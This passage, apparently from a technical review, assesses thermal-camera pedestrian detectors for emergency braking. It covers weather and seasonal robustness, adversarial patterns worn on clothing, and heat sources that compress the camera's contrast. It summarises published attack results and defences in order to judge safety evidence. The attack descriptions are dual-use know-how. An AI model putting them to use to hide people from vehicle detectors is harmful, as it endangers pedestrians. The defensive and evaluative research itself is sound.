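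Fog absorbs and scatters some of the pedestrian's radiation and adds its own, at air temperature. Over a distance d, the contrast is multiplied by e^(−βd), where β depends on the fog's density and droplet size. If fog halves the contrast every 50 m, a person 4 °C warmer than the background appears 2 °C warmer at 50 m and 1 °C warmer at 100 m. Haze particles are much smaller than the wavelength and have little effect, which is why thermal cameras do well in haze and smoke. Fog droplets can be about as large as the wavelength, and thermal cameras lose much of that advantage in dense fog. Humidity without fog removes only a few per cent of the radiation over the distances that matter for braking.

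### Eight months at a Danish harbour

The clearest measurements of how seasonal change affects detection come from a fixed thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg. In *Seasons in Drift* (2021), Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues published 298 hours of its video, recorded between January and August. They trained two detectors on 100 frames from February and tested them on 100 frames from each of three other months. YOLOv5 had an mAP of 0.79 in January, 0.49 in April and 0.48 in August. Faster R-CNN scored 0.64, 0.26 and 0.32 in the same months.

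Warmth alone cannot explain the loss, because YOLOv5 did as badly in April as in August, although April averaged 4.5 °C in these recordings, much closer to February (−0.5 °C) than to August (16.9 °C). April was also the dampest month, with an average humidity of 97% and most of the rain. Nikolov and colleagues found that both temperature and humidity correlated with the detectors' scores on individual images. The strongest correlation was 0.46, between humidity and Faster R-CNN's scores, so humidity accounted for about a fifth of their variation. For YOLOv5, temperature accounted for about 7%. Humidity may partly reflect overcast, wet weather, in which surfaces settle at similar temperatures.

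They found no significant correlation with rainfall. This is weak evidence that rain is harmless, because the recordings contain hardly any rain outside April.

When Nikolov and colleagues added 100 frames from a week in March to the training data, YOLOv5's mAP rose to 0.66 in April and 0.61 in August. Some of that gain must come from having twice as many training images, since the January score also rose, from 0.79 to 0.87. According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Okuda and colleagues found a similar result when they sorted images by air temperature. Their detector did worse outside the temperature range it was trained in, and training on a mixture of ranges restored its accuracy.

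Testing in only one season can also hide large differences between detectors. ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022), a contest based on an extended version of the Aalborg recordings, lists each entry's score by month. In January the top two entries scored 0.305 and 0.306. In September the winner scored 0.296 and the runner-up 0.142. The winner's result shows that a detector can perform almost as well when the season changes. The contest's scores are not comparable with those of Nikolov and colleagues.

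Newer networks still have this problem. Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, analysed entries from 14 teams and found failures that depended on the month. Their contest used *LTDv2* (2025), which has more than a million frames from nine months, with temperature, humidity and solar radiation recorded for each clip. A driving dataset with the same weather records would be very valuable, because LTDv2 is surveillance footage with a fixed background, while the background seen from a car changes.

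### New cities and cameras

A carmaker that trains a detector in one country will sell the car in many others. To see how well a detector works after such a move, Arbez and colleagues fine-tuned the same small network, YOLOv8n, on each dataset in turn and tested it on all of them. The table gives the AP for people in thermal images.

| Tested on | Trained on LLVIP | Trained on FLIR ADAS | Trained on M3FD | Trained on Grenoble |
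|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| FLIR ADAS | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| M3FD | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Grenoble | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The detector trained on LLVIP was nearly perfect on LLVIP but almost useless on American roads. LLVIP is one of the larger datasets, but its size did not make up for the wrong viewpoint. Performance dropped less when detectors were trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, but the drop was still large. On FLIR ADAS, for example, the detector trained in Grenoble scored 0.62, compared with 0.80 for the one trained on FLIR ADAS itself.

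The detector trained on the Grenoble images scored higher on LLVIP (0.77) than on Grenoble (0.60), so the Grenoble images are harder. More than a third of the people in them are at most 29 pixels tall. Even when Arbez and colleagues trained on Grenoble, LLVIP, M3FD and the aligned part of FLIR together, the score on Grenoble rose only to 0.65.

These results do not isolate a cause, because they come from one network and the datasets differ in camera, lens, height above the road, climate, clothing and labelling rules all at once. The Grenoble team used two models of thermal camera with different lenses, so its images would allow a better test, in which a network is trained on images from one camera and tested on images from the other in the same region. The conversion to 8 bits should also be tested separately, given how much it changed the results of Lee and colleagues in Daejeon.

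### Corruption by software

Bad weather is slow and expensive to film, so researchers also damage good images artificially. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) applied 14 kinds of corruption to the test images of LLVIP and FLIR, including noise, blur, fog, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression. They took the list from a well-known test for ordinary photographs. Each corruption has five levels of severity. They used the highest level for LLVIP but only the second level for FLIR, because FLIR's images were already compressed and stronger damage left too little to detect.

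The study compared three detectors (Faster R-CNN, FCOS and RetinaNet), all pretrained on COCO's colour photographs and fine-tuned on thermal images. For Faster R-CNN on LLVIP, AP fell from 0.94 on clean images to an average of 0.56 over the 14 corruptions. On FLIR, where the labels include cars and bicycles as well as people, it fell from 0.78 to 0.45.

Fine-tuning appears to erase some of what the network learned from colour photographs. To bring it back, Medeiros and colleagues average the two networks. A trained network is a long list of numbers, its weights, and the averaged network takes each weight from a formula:

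θ = (1 − λ) · θ_colour + λ · θ_thermal

With λ = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values before and after fine-tuning. This gives a single network that runs as fast as either of the two original networks and needs no further training. The table shows some of the results for Faster R-CNN on LLVIP.

| Corruption | Colour training only | Fine-tuned on thermal | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
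| None | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Fog | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Snow | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Low contrast | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Averaging recovered about half of the lost performance on LLVIP without reducing performance on clean images. On FLIR's road images it recovered only about a sixth, raising the mean from 0.45 to 0.51. The conference version, *WiSE-OD* (2026), adds a fourth detector, YOLOv8, and a test on M3FD. Medeiros and colleagues report that averaging also helps with this real change of scene, which is better evidence than results on any artificial corruption.

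The low-contrast results are the most worrying for a thermal camera. The fine-tuned detector found nothing, and the equal mixture did hardly better. A mixture closer to the colour network (λ = 0.2) scored 0.51 on low-contrast images and still scored 0.94 on clean ones. The best λ therefore depends on the kind of damage the designer expects. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that a future version could choose λ for each image.

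The zero does not show how the detector would perform at thermal crossover. The usual software for this corruption moves every pixel towards the average of the image. At the highest severity it keeps 5% of each pixel's difference from that average, so a pedestrian 60 grey levels brighter than the road ends up 3 levels brighter. At severity level 2 it keeps 30%, which would explain why the FLIR score fell only from 0.78 on clean images to 0.75 under low contrast. A thermal camera that stretches each frame to fill the available grey levels would undo much of this uniform fading. At crossover, one person fades while the sky, cars and buildings keep their contrast, so stretching the whole frame does little to make that person more visible.

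Other corruptions on the list have similar problems. Artificial fog adds a pale haze, as fog does in a photograph, whereas real fog in a thermal image makes distant objects appear closer to air temperature. The colour network performed better than the fine-tuned one in artificial fog, presumably because COCO includes some hazy photographs. Mixing COCO back into the training data may therefore help more with photographic fog than with thermal fog. Artificial snow and frost also imitate what an ordinary camera records, but a layer of ice on a thermal camera's window blocks the view completely.

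Blur and random noise are more realistic. Kim and An show a real FLIR image in which motion blur made their detector miss a cyclist. But the noise in the test varies randomly from pixel to pixel, while drift in a microbolometer leaves a fixed pattern. *Linear Support Tensor Machine* (2016) lists further distortions of thermal images, such as halos around objects and hotspots, that have no counterpart among the 14 corruptions. Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge that artificial corruptions may not capture hardware-specific noise or extreme weather.

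The benchmark is still useful for comparing training methods, and it exposed a weakness of fine-tuning. For safety evidence, a better method would be to start from the raw 16-bit frame, reduce the temperature difference between one pedestrian and the immediate background to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 °C, and then apply the camera's own conversion to 8 bits. The Grenoble set and the second version of FLIR ADAS both include 16-bit images, so researchers could do this now.

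### From frames to encounters

All these scores count boxes in single images, but misses in consecutive frames tend to occur together. How much this raises the risk over a whole encounter depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across people. Suppose a detector has a miss rate of 10% per frame and the car has ten frames in which to find someone. If misses were independent, the chance of missing that person in all ten would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The table compares this case with two others that have the same miss rate.

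| How the misses fall | Miss rate per frame | Chance of missing a given pedestrian in all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 10% chance of a miss in each frame | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5% of people have a 90% chance in each frame, the rest about 6% | 10% | 1 in 57 |
| The detector never finds 10% of people and always finds the rest | 10% | 1 in 10 |

If a detector misses a pedestrian with probability q in each frame, and the misses are otherwise independent, the probability of n misses in a row is q^n. The risk over all pedestrians is the average of q^n, which is never smaller than the nth power of the average q. The two are equal only when all pedestrians are equally hard to detect, which is not the case in thermal images.

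Extending the time from ten frames to 60 reduces the risk in the second row from 1 in 57 to about 1 in 11,000, but the risk in the third row stays at 1 in 10. A small, distant pedestrian is closer to the second row because their image grows as the car approaches. A person at thermal crossover is closer to the third because approaching does not change the temperature difference between the coat and the wall.

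The public datasets are poorly suited to measuring this. The Grenoble team kept one image every three seconds to make the training set more varied. At 50 km/h a car covers 42 m in that time, so a whole encounter may leave only one or two images. At that rate, the 832 test images represent about 42 minutes of driving. Arbez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation of emergency braking would also have to account for motion and continuity over time. Such an evaluation would need unbroken recordings, labels that track each pedestrian from frame to frame, and a score for the share of pedestrians detected while the car could still stop, with separate results for hot evenings, rain and winter clothes.

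False detections cluster in the same way. A detector that mistakes a warm bollard for a child will probably do so in many consecutive frames, and a tracker that requires five consecutive detections will then pass the false detection to the braking system.

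## Physical experiments that change how a person appears in infrared

Weather, clothing and warm walls weaken a pedestrian's thermal outline, but since 2021 researchers have also altered it deliberately by giving people something to hold or wear that makes parts of the body look warmer or cooler. The camera works normally in these experiments, unlike in attacks that use heat sources to disturb its image processing. The experiments show that a person can stand a few metres from a thermal camera, with plenty of contrast, and still go undetected, but they provide much less evidence about whether a car would fail to brake.

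### Why a broken outline can hide a person

A colour photograph gives a detector many clues that a person is present, such as skin, hair and patterned fabric. A thermal image has one brightness value per pixel and little texture, so the detector depends heavily on shape, typically a head above a broad, continuous torso. The first layers of the network respond to edges between warm and cool areas. Later layers combine those edges into larger shapes, and the last layers use them to compute a confidence score.

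An adversarial pattern is an arrangement of warmer and cooler areas chosen to make a detector fail. It can lower the score by hiding part of the body, which removes evidence for a person, and by adding edges that the network has learned to treat as evidence against one. A much simplified detector shows the difference. Suppose it adds up its evidence to a total z and converts this to a score:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

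If the head contributes 1, the torso 1.5, the legs 1 and a fixed offset −1.5, their sum z is 2 and the score is 0.88. A plain object in front of the torso removes the torso's 1.5 and lowers the score to 0.62, still above a threshold of 0.5. If a pattern on the object makes the torso area contribute −1, the score falls to 0.38 and the detector no longer reports the person.

Real networks combine evidence in far more complicated ways, but Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report signs of a similar process in *Thermal Topology Collapse*. They applied Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to the detector YOLOv3. For an ordinary pedestrian, the map was strongest on the torso. When the person wore an adversarial pattern, the map became weak and diffuse and did not shift to another object. The detector had apparently lost its evidence for a person without mistaking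 the person for something else.

### The 2021 board and its controls

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports the first physical experiment of this kind, which also has the best controls. People held a board that produced a pattern of warm spots. The target detector was YOLOv3, which the researchers had fine-tuned on FLIR images of people more than 120 pixels tall. The detector had an average precision (AP) of 0.85 on ordinary test images.

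Several people walked the same path three times: once with the patterned board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with nothing. The 20 videos, half of them recorded indoors, show the person 3 to 15 m away and up to 45° to either side. They gave 1,853 frames for each condition. AP fell by 34.48% with the patterned board and by 14.91% with the blank one.

The blank board covered as much of the body as the patterned board and forced people to hold their arms in the same way. It caused a loss of 14.91 points, which is 43% of the 34.48 points lost with the patterned board. The pattern itself therefore accounts for about 20 points.

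The patterned board gave off heat and the blank one presumably did not, so the 20-point difference reflects both the extra heat and its arrangement. A third board, with the same heat arranged at random, would separate the two effects. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulation by pasting patches onto recorded images. Random noise lowered AP by 25%, a blank patch by 30% and the chosen pattern by 64%, so the arrangement probably matters a good deal.

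With the blank patch's effect subtracted, the pattern was responsible for 34 points in simulation and 20 in the videos, so its effect on a real board was a little over half as large as in simulation. Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error for the 20 points. Frames from one walk are not independent, so the number of separate trials is closer to the number of videos than to the 1,853 frames.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a second board, designed to work against several detectors at once, on two detectors not used in its design. AP fell by 21.67% for Cascade R-CNN and by 25.17% for RetinaNet. They do not report how much a blank board lowered AP for these two detectors. If the drop was the same 15% as for YOLOv3, the pattern itself added only about 7 and 10 points.

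The blank board, a plain piece of cardboard, lowered AP by 15%. This matters even if nobody attacks a car, because people cross roads carrying boxes, pushing prams and holding umbrellas. Developers can test for this weakness without an adversarial pattern and reduce it by adding partly hidden people to the training images.

### From a board to a universal patch

Later studies replaced the conspicuous board with things a person can wear. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), a typical example, reports that its patches performed better than earlier adversarial clothing from the front and similarly at 3 to 6 m. The patches still worked at angles up to 60° from the front.

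The early attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker could inspect the network's internal calculations. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a black-box attack, which needs only the detector's outputs, and reports success rates above 80% at most of the distances and angles tested. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) describes another black-box attack, using simpler shapes. Other researchers have designed patterns to affect thermal and ordinary cameras at the same time.

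Most of these attacks needed a new pattern for each person, pose or scene. In March 2026 Hu and colleagues published a universal patch, one pattern designed to work on many people without further adjustment. They first tested the approach in simulation on five datasets and nine detectors, designing one pattern for each combination of detector and dataset. They then measured the share of previously detected people whose detection confidence fell below 0.5. The table shows the results for three of the detectors and the average over all nine.

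| Dataset | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | DETR | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR, version 1.3 | 90% | 62% | 20% | 59% |
| FLIR, version 2 | 95% | 47% | 37% | 63% |
| LLVIP | 91% | 45% | 62% | 72% |
| MFNet | 95% | 86% | 47% | 78% |
| M3FD | 84% | 36% | 13% | 53% |

The choice of detector made more difference than the choice of dataset. DETR is a transformer, a network that compares every part of an image with every other part, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this weakens the effect of a local disturbance. Even so, the patch stopped DETR from detecting 62% of people on LLVIP. All nine detectors were trained only on the first FLIR set, so they were probably less confident on the other four datasets even without the patch. A detection with a confidence score of 0.6 is easier to push below 0.5 than one with a score of 0.95.

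Some results suggest that much of the effect comes from covering the body. When Hu and colleagues tried patterns designed for one detector on another, several worked better than the pattern designed for the detector being tested. This would be surprising if the patterns worked by exploiting weaknesses specific to one network. Hu and colleagues report no control using a plain patch of the same size, which would have shown how much covering contributes.

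The physical test used 232 images of people wearing the patches, taken with a thermal camera on a tripod at distances from 4.8 to 8.4 m. YOLOv3 was the only detector tested. The reported success rate is 92.59% overall, 100% up to 6 m and 85% at 8.4 m.

This is much higher than the same detector's 62% in simulation on the FLIR images, although physical attacks are normally weaker than simulated ones because of lighting, posture and the limits of real materials. The most likely explanation is that the physical scenes were easier for the attacker, with people close to a fixed camera in only a few settings. The garment that carried the patches may also have hidden some body heat itself. Photographing the same people in the same garment without patches would test this.

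The percentages also do not fit the number of images at each distance. At 7.2 m, for example, the reported 96.55% matches 28 successes out of 29, but Hu and colleagues list 37 images. They presumably left out people whom the detector would have missed anyway, as their definition of success requires. How they identified those people is unclear.

### What counts as success

The 34% from 2021 and the 93% from 2026 measure different things, so they do not show that attacks have become almost three times as effective.

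| | Board, 2021 | Universal patch, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Fall in AP | Confidence below 0.5 |
| Result | 34.48% | 92.59% |
| Controls | Blank board, no board | None reported |
| Distance | 3 to 15 m | 4.8 to 8.4 m |
| Images | 1,853 per condition | 232 |
| People | "Several" | Not reported |
| Detectors tested physically | 3 | 1 |
| Moving car, tracking or braking | None reported | None reported |

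The 2026 definition counts a drop in the detector's confidence from 0.55 to 0.45 as a complete success for the attacker, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 as a failure. At YOLO's usual default threshold of 0.25, the detector would still draw a box around a person who scores 0.45. A graph of attack success against confidence threshold would let a carmaker find the result for the threshold its own system uses.

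Distance is a more serious limitation. Zhu and colleagues excluded anyone less than 120 pixels tall, as did the 2023 and 2026 studies of black-box patches. The FLIR camera has 512 rows of pixels over a vertical field of view of 37°, so a 1.75 m person who is 120 pixels tall is about 11 m away. A car at 40 km/h needs about 13 m to stop, so every physical image in the 2026 study shows a person too close for a car at that speed to stop in time.

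To cause a collision, a pattern would have to hide the person much earlier, from the moment the camera could first detect them until braking could no longer help. At those distances a pattern covers only a few pixels, and its details blur together. The fall from 100% at 6 m to 85% at 8.4 m fits this. But a distant person has a lower detection score even without a pattern, so a weaker disturbance may be enough to hide them. Measurements from about 15 to 60 m are needed to determine which effect is larger.

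A tracker could also make the pattern more or less effective. Suppose the pattern hides a person in 85% of frames, as it did at 8.4 m, and that each frame is independent. Over 60 frames, or two seconds of video, the detector would report the person in about nine frames. A tracker that requires five consecutive detections would confirm the person in fewer than 1% of encounters. One that requires any five detections within the two seconds would do so in about 96%. These figures are only illustrative, because misses cluster in practice.

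### Training on partly covered people

If covering the body causes much of the loss, a detector should improve when it is trained on images of partly covered people. Strack, Waseda and colleagues tested this with YOLOv5 in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023). They pasted patches of random size, shape and position, none taken from an attack, onto the training images and trained the network to detect "patch" as a separate class from people.

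They then simulated several attacks on 84 FLIR images containing 154 people. The wearable attack in the table simulates one that other researchers had carried out physically.

| Test images | AP after standard training | AP after training with random patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Random noise patch | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Simulated wearable attack | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The defence recovered most of the loss without reducing performance on ordinary images or lengthening training. A version that generated new adversarial patches during training took five times as long to train and performed about equally well. With the defence in place, the wearable attack lowered performance only five points more than random noise did. Strack and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors come from hiding the body, which is consistent with the 2021 result for the blank board.

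They also argue that infrared patches are less effective than people had believed. The evidence supports this for the attacks they tried, on a small set of large, nearby pedestrians. The results for the undefended network also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14 under the wearable attack.

If a network that detects patches as well as people finds a patch but no person, the vehicle could also treat the patch as a possible pedestrian and slow down. The drawback is that real streets have many cool rectangles on warm backgrounds, and the vehicle could slow down unnecessarily for each one that the network labels as a patch.

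### Adversarial training with a physical rule

Adversarial training takes a more direct approach, by attacking the network while it learns. For each training image x with correct labels y, software searches for a slightly altered image x′ on which the network does worst. The network then adjusts its weights θ to reduce its error L on that altered image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

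Zhao and colleagues tested their networks with changes of at most 8 grey levels out of 255 to any pixel (the limit ε). These changes are nearly invisible, but they reduced the mAP of a normally trained YOLOv8 on M3FD from 0.82 to 0.12.

Knowledge-guided adversarial training uses the order of brightness between classes, which Zhao and colleagues measured in M3FD. Before training, software ranks the classes in each image by average brightness within the labelled boxes and calculates how stable each pair's order is across the dataset. If cars are brighter than people in 80% of the images that contain both, and darker in 20%, the stability is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A pair that always has the same order scores 1, and one whose order is random scores 0.

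During training, the software looks at the boxes that the network predicts on an attacked image and ranks the classes again, this time by the brightness inside those boxes. A misplaced box takes in background or part of another object, which can change the order. The software compares the two rankings with the Spearman rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of classes and d is the difference between a class's two ranks. If there are three classes and the network's boxes swap two neighbouring ones, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.5. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

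The correlation sets how much the image counts in the next adjustment of the network:

w = 1 − ln(1 + 0.5·ρ)

An image with the correct order has a weight of 0.59 and one with a reversed order has a weight of 1.69, so the second counts almost three times as much in training. A stability factor also raises the weight of images whose orderings are stable, by at most 12% with the published settings. In tests on M3FD, weighting by order raised the mAP under attack from 0.61 to 0.68, and adding the stability factor raised it to 0.70.

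The rule only affects training, so it adds no delay once the network is in a vehicle, but nothing then checks whether the network's boxes are physically plausible. Some of the gain may also come from giving more weight to difficult images in general, since poor boxes produce poor rankings. Weighting images by detection error alone would help test this.

The next table gives YOLOv8's mAP on ordinary images, followed by its mAP under one of the standard attacks. The middle column is for SALC, an existing method that combines adversarial training with changes to the network's structure.

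| Dataset | Standard training | SALC | SALC with the physical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3FD | 0.82 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| FLIR ADAS | 0.69 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.53 |
| KAIST | 0.75 / 0.07 | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.57 |

Zhao and colleagues say that their method improves accuracy on ordinary images as well as under attack, which is true compared with SALC. Compared with standard training, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 8 points in all three datasets. Training takes only 4% longer than with SALC.

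Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On M3FD, the defended network gains 58 points under attack and loses about 8 otherwise, so its average over all images is higher only if more than about 12% of them are under attack. Almost every image a car records will be free of attacks, so a developer who adopts this defence would accept more errors every day in return for protection in rare cases. The protection may still be worth having, since an attacker chooses when to attack. But the developer would have to show that the extra errors don't include pedestrians in the car's path, which can't be determined from mAP over six classes.

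The defense had mixed results under natural disturbances. On M3FD, the defended YOLOv8 scored higher than the standard network under random noise (0.61 against 0.52) but lower under blur (0.52 against 0.57).

The method also gave little protection against patches. Zhao and colleagues simulated the 2023 infrared patch attack on FLIR images of people the detector had found with high confidence. The patch still hid 65.63% of them, compared with about 71% for SALC alone. This is as expected, because the network had learned to resist faint changes spread over the whole image, while a patch makes a large change in one place. Strack and colleagues tested the same attack on a network trained with random patches, and AP was 0.91, compared with 0.50 after standard training. They used a different detector and only 97 images, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable, but the results suggest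 that a defence works best against the kind of disturbance used in training.

### Repairing the image

Another possible defence is to find the altered area of the image and repaint it before the image reaches the detector. Hu and colleagues tried one such restoration method against their universal patch, using YOLOv3 and the MFNet images. The method reduced the attack's success rate from 86.21% to 66.09%.

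They attribute this weak result to the pattern's smoothness. Adversarial patches for ordinary cameras usually contain fine, unnatural texture that software can locate and remove. Heat spreads, so a thermal pattern has soft boundaries that resemble folds in clothing. Even when the software finds the right area, it has to estimate what the torso underneath looked like. A poor estimate leaves the outline broken, so the body may still appear partly covered in the repaired image.

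Hu and colleagues conclude that restoration is insufficient against their patch, but they tested only one method. Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate realistic image content, to locate and rebuild the affected area. Zhao and colleagues cite DIFFender as an example for infrared images. Such a model might restore a torso more convincingly, but it could also add a person who was not there. Running it on every frame would also take too long for emergency braking.

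### Attacks that take the defence into account

Most tests of a defence reuse a pattern designed for the undefended detector. An attacker who knows about the defence would design a new pattern, which is called an adaptive attack. Hu and colleagues provide the only clear example in these studies.

The researchers retrained YOLOv3 on a mixture of attacked and ordinary images in a ratio of five to one. This reduced the original pattern's success rate from 86.21% to 28.16%. They then designed a new pattern against the retrained detector, which succeeded 36.89% of the time. Testing with only the original pattern had therefore overstated the defence by about nine percentage points, but adversarial training still removed more than half of the attack's effect.

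The adaptive figure is a minimum, because it comes from one team testing one family of patterns in simulation. A different kind of pattern or a longer search might do better. Hu and colleagues do not report how the retrained detector performed on ordinary images. Retraining used five attacked images for every ordinary one, so performance on ordinary images could have dropped substantially.

Other results need the same caution. Strack and colleagues do not say whether they redesigned the wearable attack against their defended network, so the network's AP of 0.76 may be optimistic. Zhao and colleagues used standard attacks and report none designed around their brightness rule. An attacker who knew the rule might look for changes that hide the person without changing the order of the classes.

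### Certified defences

A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no pattern within stated limits can succeed. For patches, the limits are usually on their size and number. One common design makes many copies of the image and blanks out a different area in each. The areas overlap so that, wherever a patch of the permitted size lies, at least one copy hides it completely. The patch has no effect in that copy because none of its pixels reach the network.

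A developer can therefore check the guarantee on ordinary images, without inventing any attacks. If the detector finds a person in every copy, and the system accepts a detection from a single copy, then the detector will also find that person when they wear any patch within the limits, whatever its pattern.

With 36 copies per frame, a camera that records 30 frames a second needs 1,080 passes through the network each second, which is a lot of computation for a car. Accepting a detection from any copy also increases false obstacles. If each pass had an independent 0.1% chance of producing one, the chance per frame would rise to about 3.5%. Requiring several copies to agree would reduce false obstacles but weaken the guarantee.

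The guarantee also covers only people whom the detector can still recognise with part of the body blanked out. The blank board exposed this weakness in 2021, and training with random patches would probably be a necessary first step. The blanked area, or mask, must be at least as large as the patch, so masking a pattern that covers most of a coat would leave little more than the head and legs visible. The mask could cover a small, distant pedestrian completely.

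Strack et al., Zhao et al. and Hu et al. did not test a certified defence. Researchers could fairly easily check how many pedestrians in the FLIR or Grenoble images qualify for a certified guarantee, and at what distance, because this needs only a trained detector and existing recordings.

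## Experiments on the camera's own image processing

A patterned coat changes the radiation a thermal camera receives from the wearer, whereas heat elsewhere in the scene can disrupt how the camera turns radiation into an image. This disruption can make an ordinary pedestrian fade or a person appear where nobody is standing. Exhaust pipes and sunlight may have the same effect, so the problem also matters to carmakers that do not expect attacks.

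Most of the evidence comes from *The Heat is On*, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues from three universities and Toyota InfoTech Labs presented at a security conference in February 2026. Toyota InfoTech Labs also helped fund the work. The researchers tested three cameras, which they class as automotive (FLIR Boson), robotic (InfiRay T2S) and drone (XK-C130), with the detectors YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. They found weaknesses in equalization, non-uniformity correction and the lens.

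### How a hot object compresses contrast

If a camera uses linear scaling and its sensor values are proportional to temperature, two surfaces whose temperatures differ by ΔT end up

Δg = 255 · ΔT / (T_max − T_min)

grey levels apart, where T_max and T_min are the highest and lowest temperatures in the frame. Suppose everything in view on a summer evening is between 10 and 40 °C, and a pedestrian at 34 °C stands in front of a wall at 26 °C. The pedestrian is 255 × 8/30 = 68 levels brighter than the wall. Then a motorcycle pulls up, and part of its exhaust is at 240 °C. The scale now has to cover 230 °C instead of 30 °C, so the pedestrian is only 255 × 8/230, or about 9 levels, brighter than the wall.

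Each grey level now covers 0.9 °C instead of 0.12 °C, so the small differences that mark out an arm or the edge of a sleeve largely disappear. The true loss would probably be greater, because emitted radiation rises faster than temperature. Planck's law gives a difference of about 5 levels, unless the exhaust exceeds the sensor's range and registers as cooler than it is.

Unlike at thermal crossover, the raw 14-bit frame still contains the pedestrian's full contrast. A better conversion to 8 bits could therefore recover it.

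According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, suppliers that use plateau equalization instead of linear scaling hold about 42% of the market for automotive thermal cameras. The researchers argue that this method also becomes linear when the temperatures in a scene vary so widely that no single value is common enough to reach the plateau limit, because the camera then has nothing to clip and redistribute. They counted the scenes in three public datasets that meet this condition at two settings of the limit.

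| Dataset | Limit of 2,500 | Limit of 3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR ADAS | 19% | 32% |
| ASL | 35% | 56% |
| LTIR | 61% | 70% |

FLIR ADAS is the dataset most relevant to cars, and between a fifth and a third of its scenes were prone to linear scaling by this measure. That does not mean a detector missed anyone in those scenes. The share also depends heavily on the limit, which is typically between 1,000 and 4,095, and the study does not report which values carmakers use.

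The explanation itself is open to doubt. In standard plateau equalization, a limit has no effect if no value reaches it, so the method reduces to ordinary histogram equalization. An exhaust that fills 0.2% of the frame would then take up about half a grey level and leave the pedestrian's contrast almost unchanged. The standard method comes close to linear scaling only when the limit is very low.

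The tested cameras may use a different version, and the losses the team measured with real cameras do not depend on the explanation. But a carmaker would have to determine which explanation is correct before adjusting the limit, because one implies raising it and the other implies lowering it.

### Missed pedestrians in simulation and on the road

To measure the effect on detectors, Bhupathiraju and colleagues recorded a heat source with the Boson camera, added it digitally to the FLIR validation images and applied linear scaling. The table gives the mAP at 50% overlap. The car results are for the hottest source they simulated.

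| Detector | Pedestrians, before | Pedestrians, with heat source | Cars, with heat source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.30 | below 0.1 | below 0.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.73 | below 0.1 | below 0.15 |

The paper's abstract reports a 50% drop for pedestrians, but a fall from 0.73 to below 0.1 is a drop of more than 86%.

Only the Faster R-CNN result is strong evidence. Arbez and colleagues reached an AP of 0.80 for people on FLIR ADAS with a small version of YOLOv8, so the two YOLO detectors in this study were performing poorly before anyone added heat. It is also unclear whether the "before" scores came from linearly scaled images or from the camera's own conversion. If they came from the latter, part of the drop is due to the switch to linear scaling. Lee and colleagues found that changing the conversion can greatly alter a detector's score even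 without a heat source.

YOLOv8's score fell more gradually than the others as the simulated source became hotter. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest this is because the model's original training included images with altered brightness and contrast. If so, developers could reduce the problem with little effort by adding compressed thermal images to the training set, though the study did not test this.

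The team also simulated the effect with two other equalization methods. CLAHE equalizes each region of the image separately, while BBHE splits the histogram at its mean and equalizes the two halves. Faster R-CNN missed 81% of pedestrians with CLAHE and 87% with BBHE. The YOLO detectors missed between 66% and 78%. A detector with an AP of 0.30 may miss up to 70% of pedestrians even without a heat source. The paper gives no baseline for this comparison, so the YOLO figures are hard to interpret.

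Outdoor tests with real cameras avoid some of these problems. With stationary cameras and no heat source, all three detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time. With the heat source, they missed the pedestrian in every image from the Boson and the T2S, by day and at night. The team then mounted the cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h towards a standing pedestrian, starting 50 m away.

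| Camera | Pedestrian missed at 40 km/h |
|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% with all three detectors |
| InfiRay T2S | 100% with both YOLO detectors, 93% with Faster R-CNN |
| XK-C130 | 43% to 78%, depending on the detector |

In the slides for their conference talk, Bhupathiraju and colleagues give 73% for the T2S, lower than any of the paper's three figures for that camera.

Unlike most tests of patterns on clothing, this one began at a distance well beyond the about 13 m that a car needs to stop from 40 km/h, so it is more relevant to braking.

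The XK-C130 lost the least. Its maker has not disclosed how it equalizes images, but the result suggests that the choice of processing can make a large difference. The T2S and the XK-C130 also differ in sensor and lens, so their processing would be worth comparing on identical raw frames.

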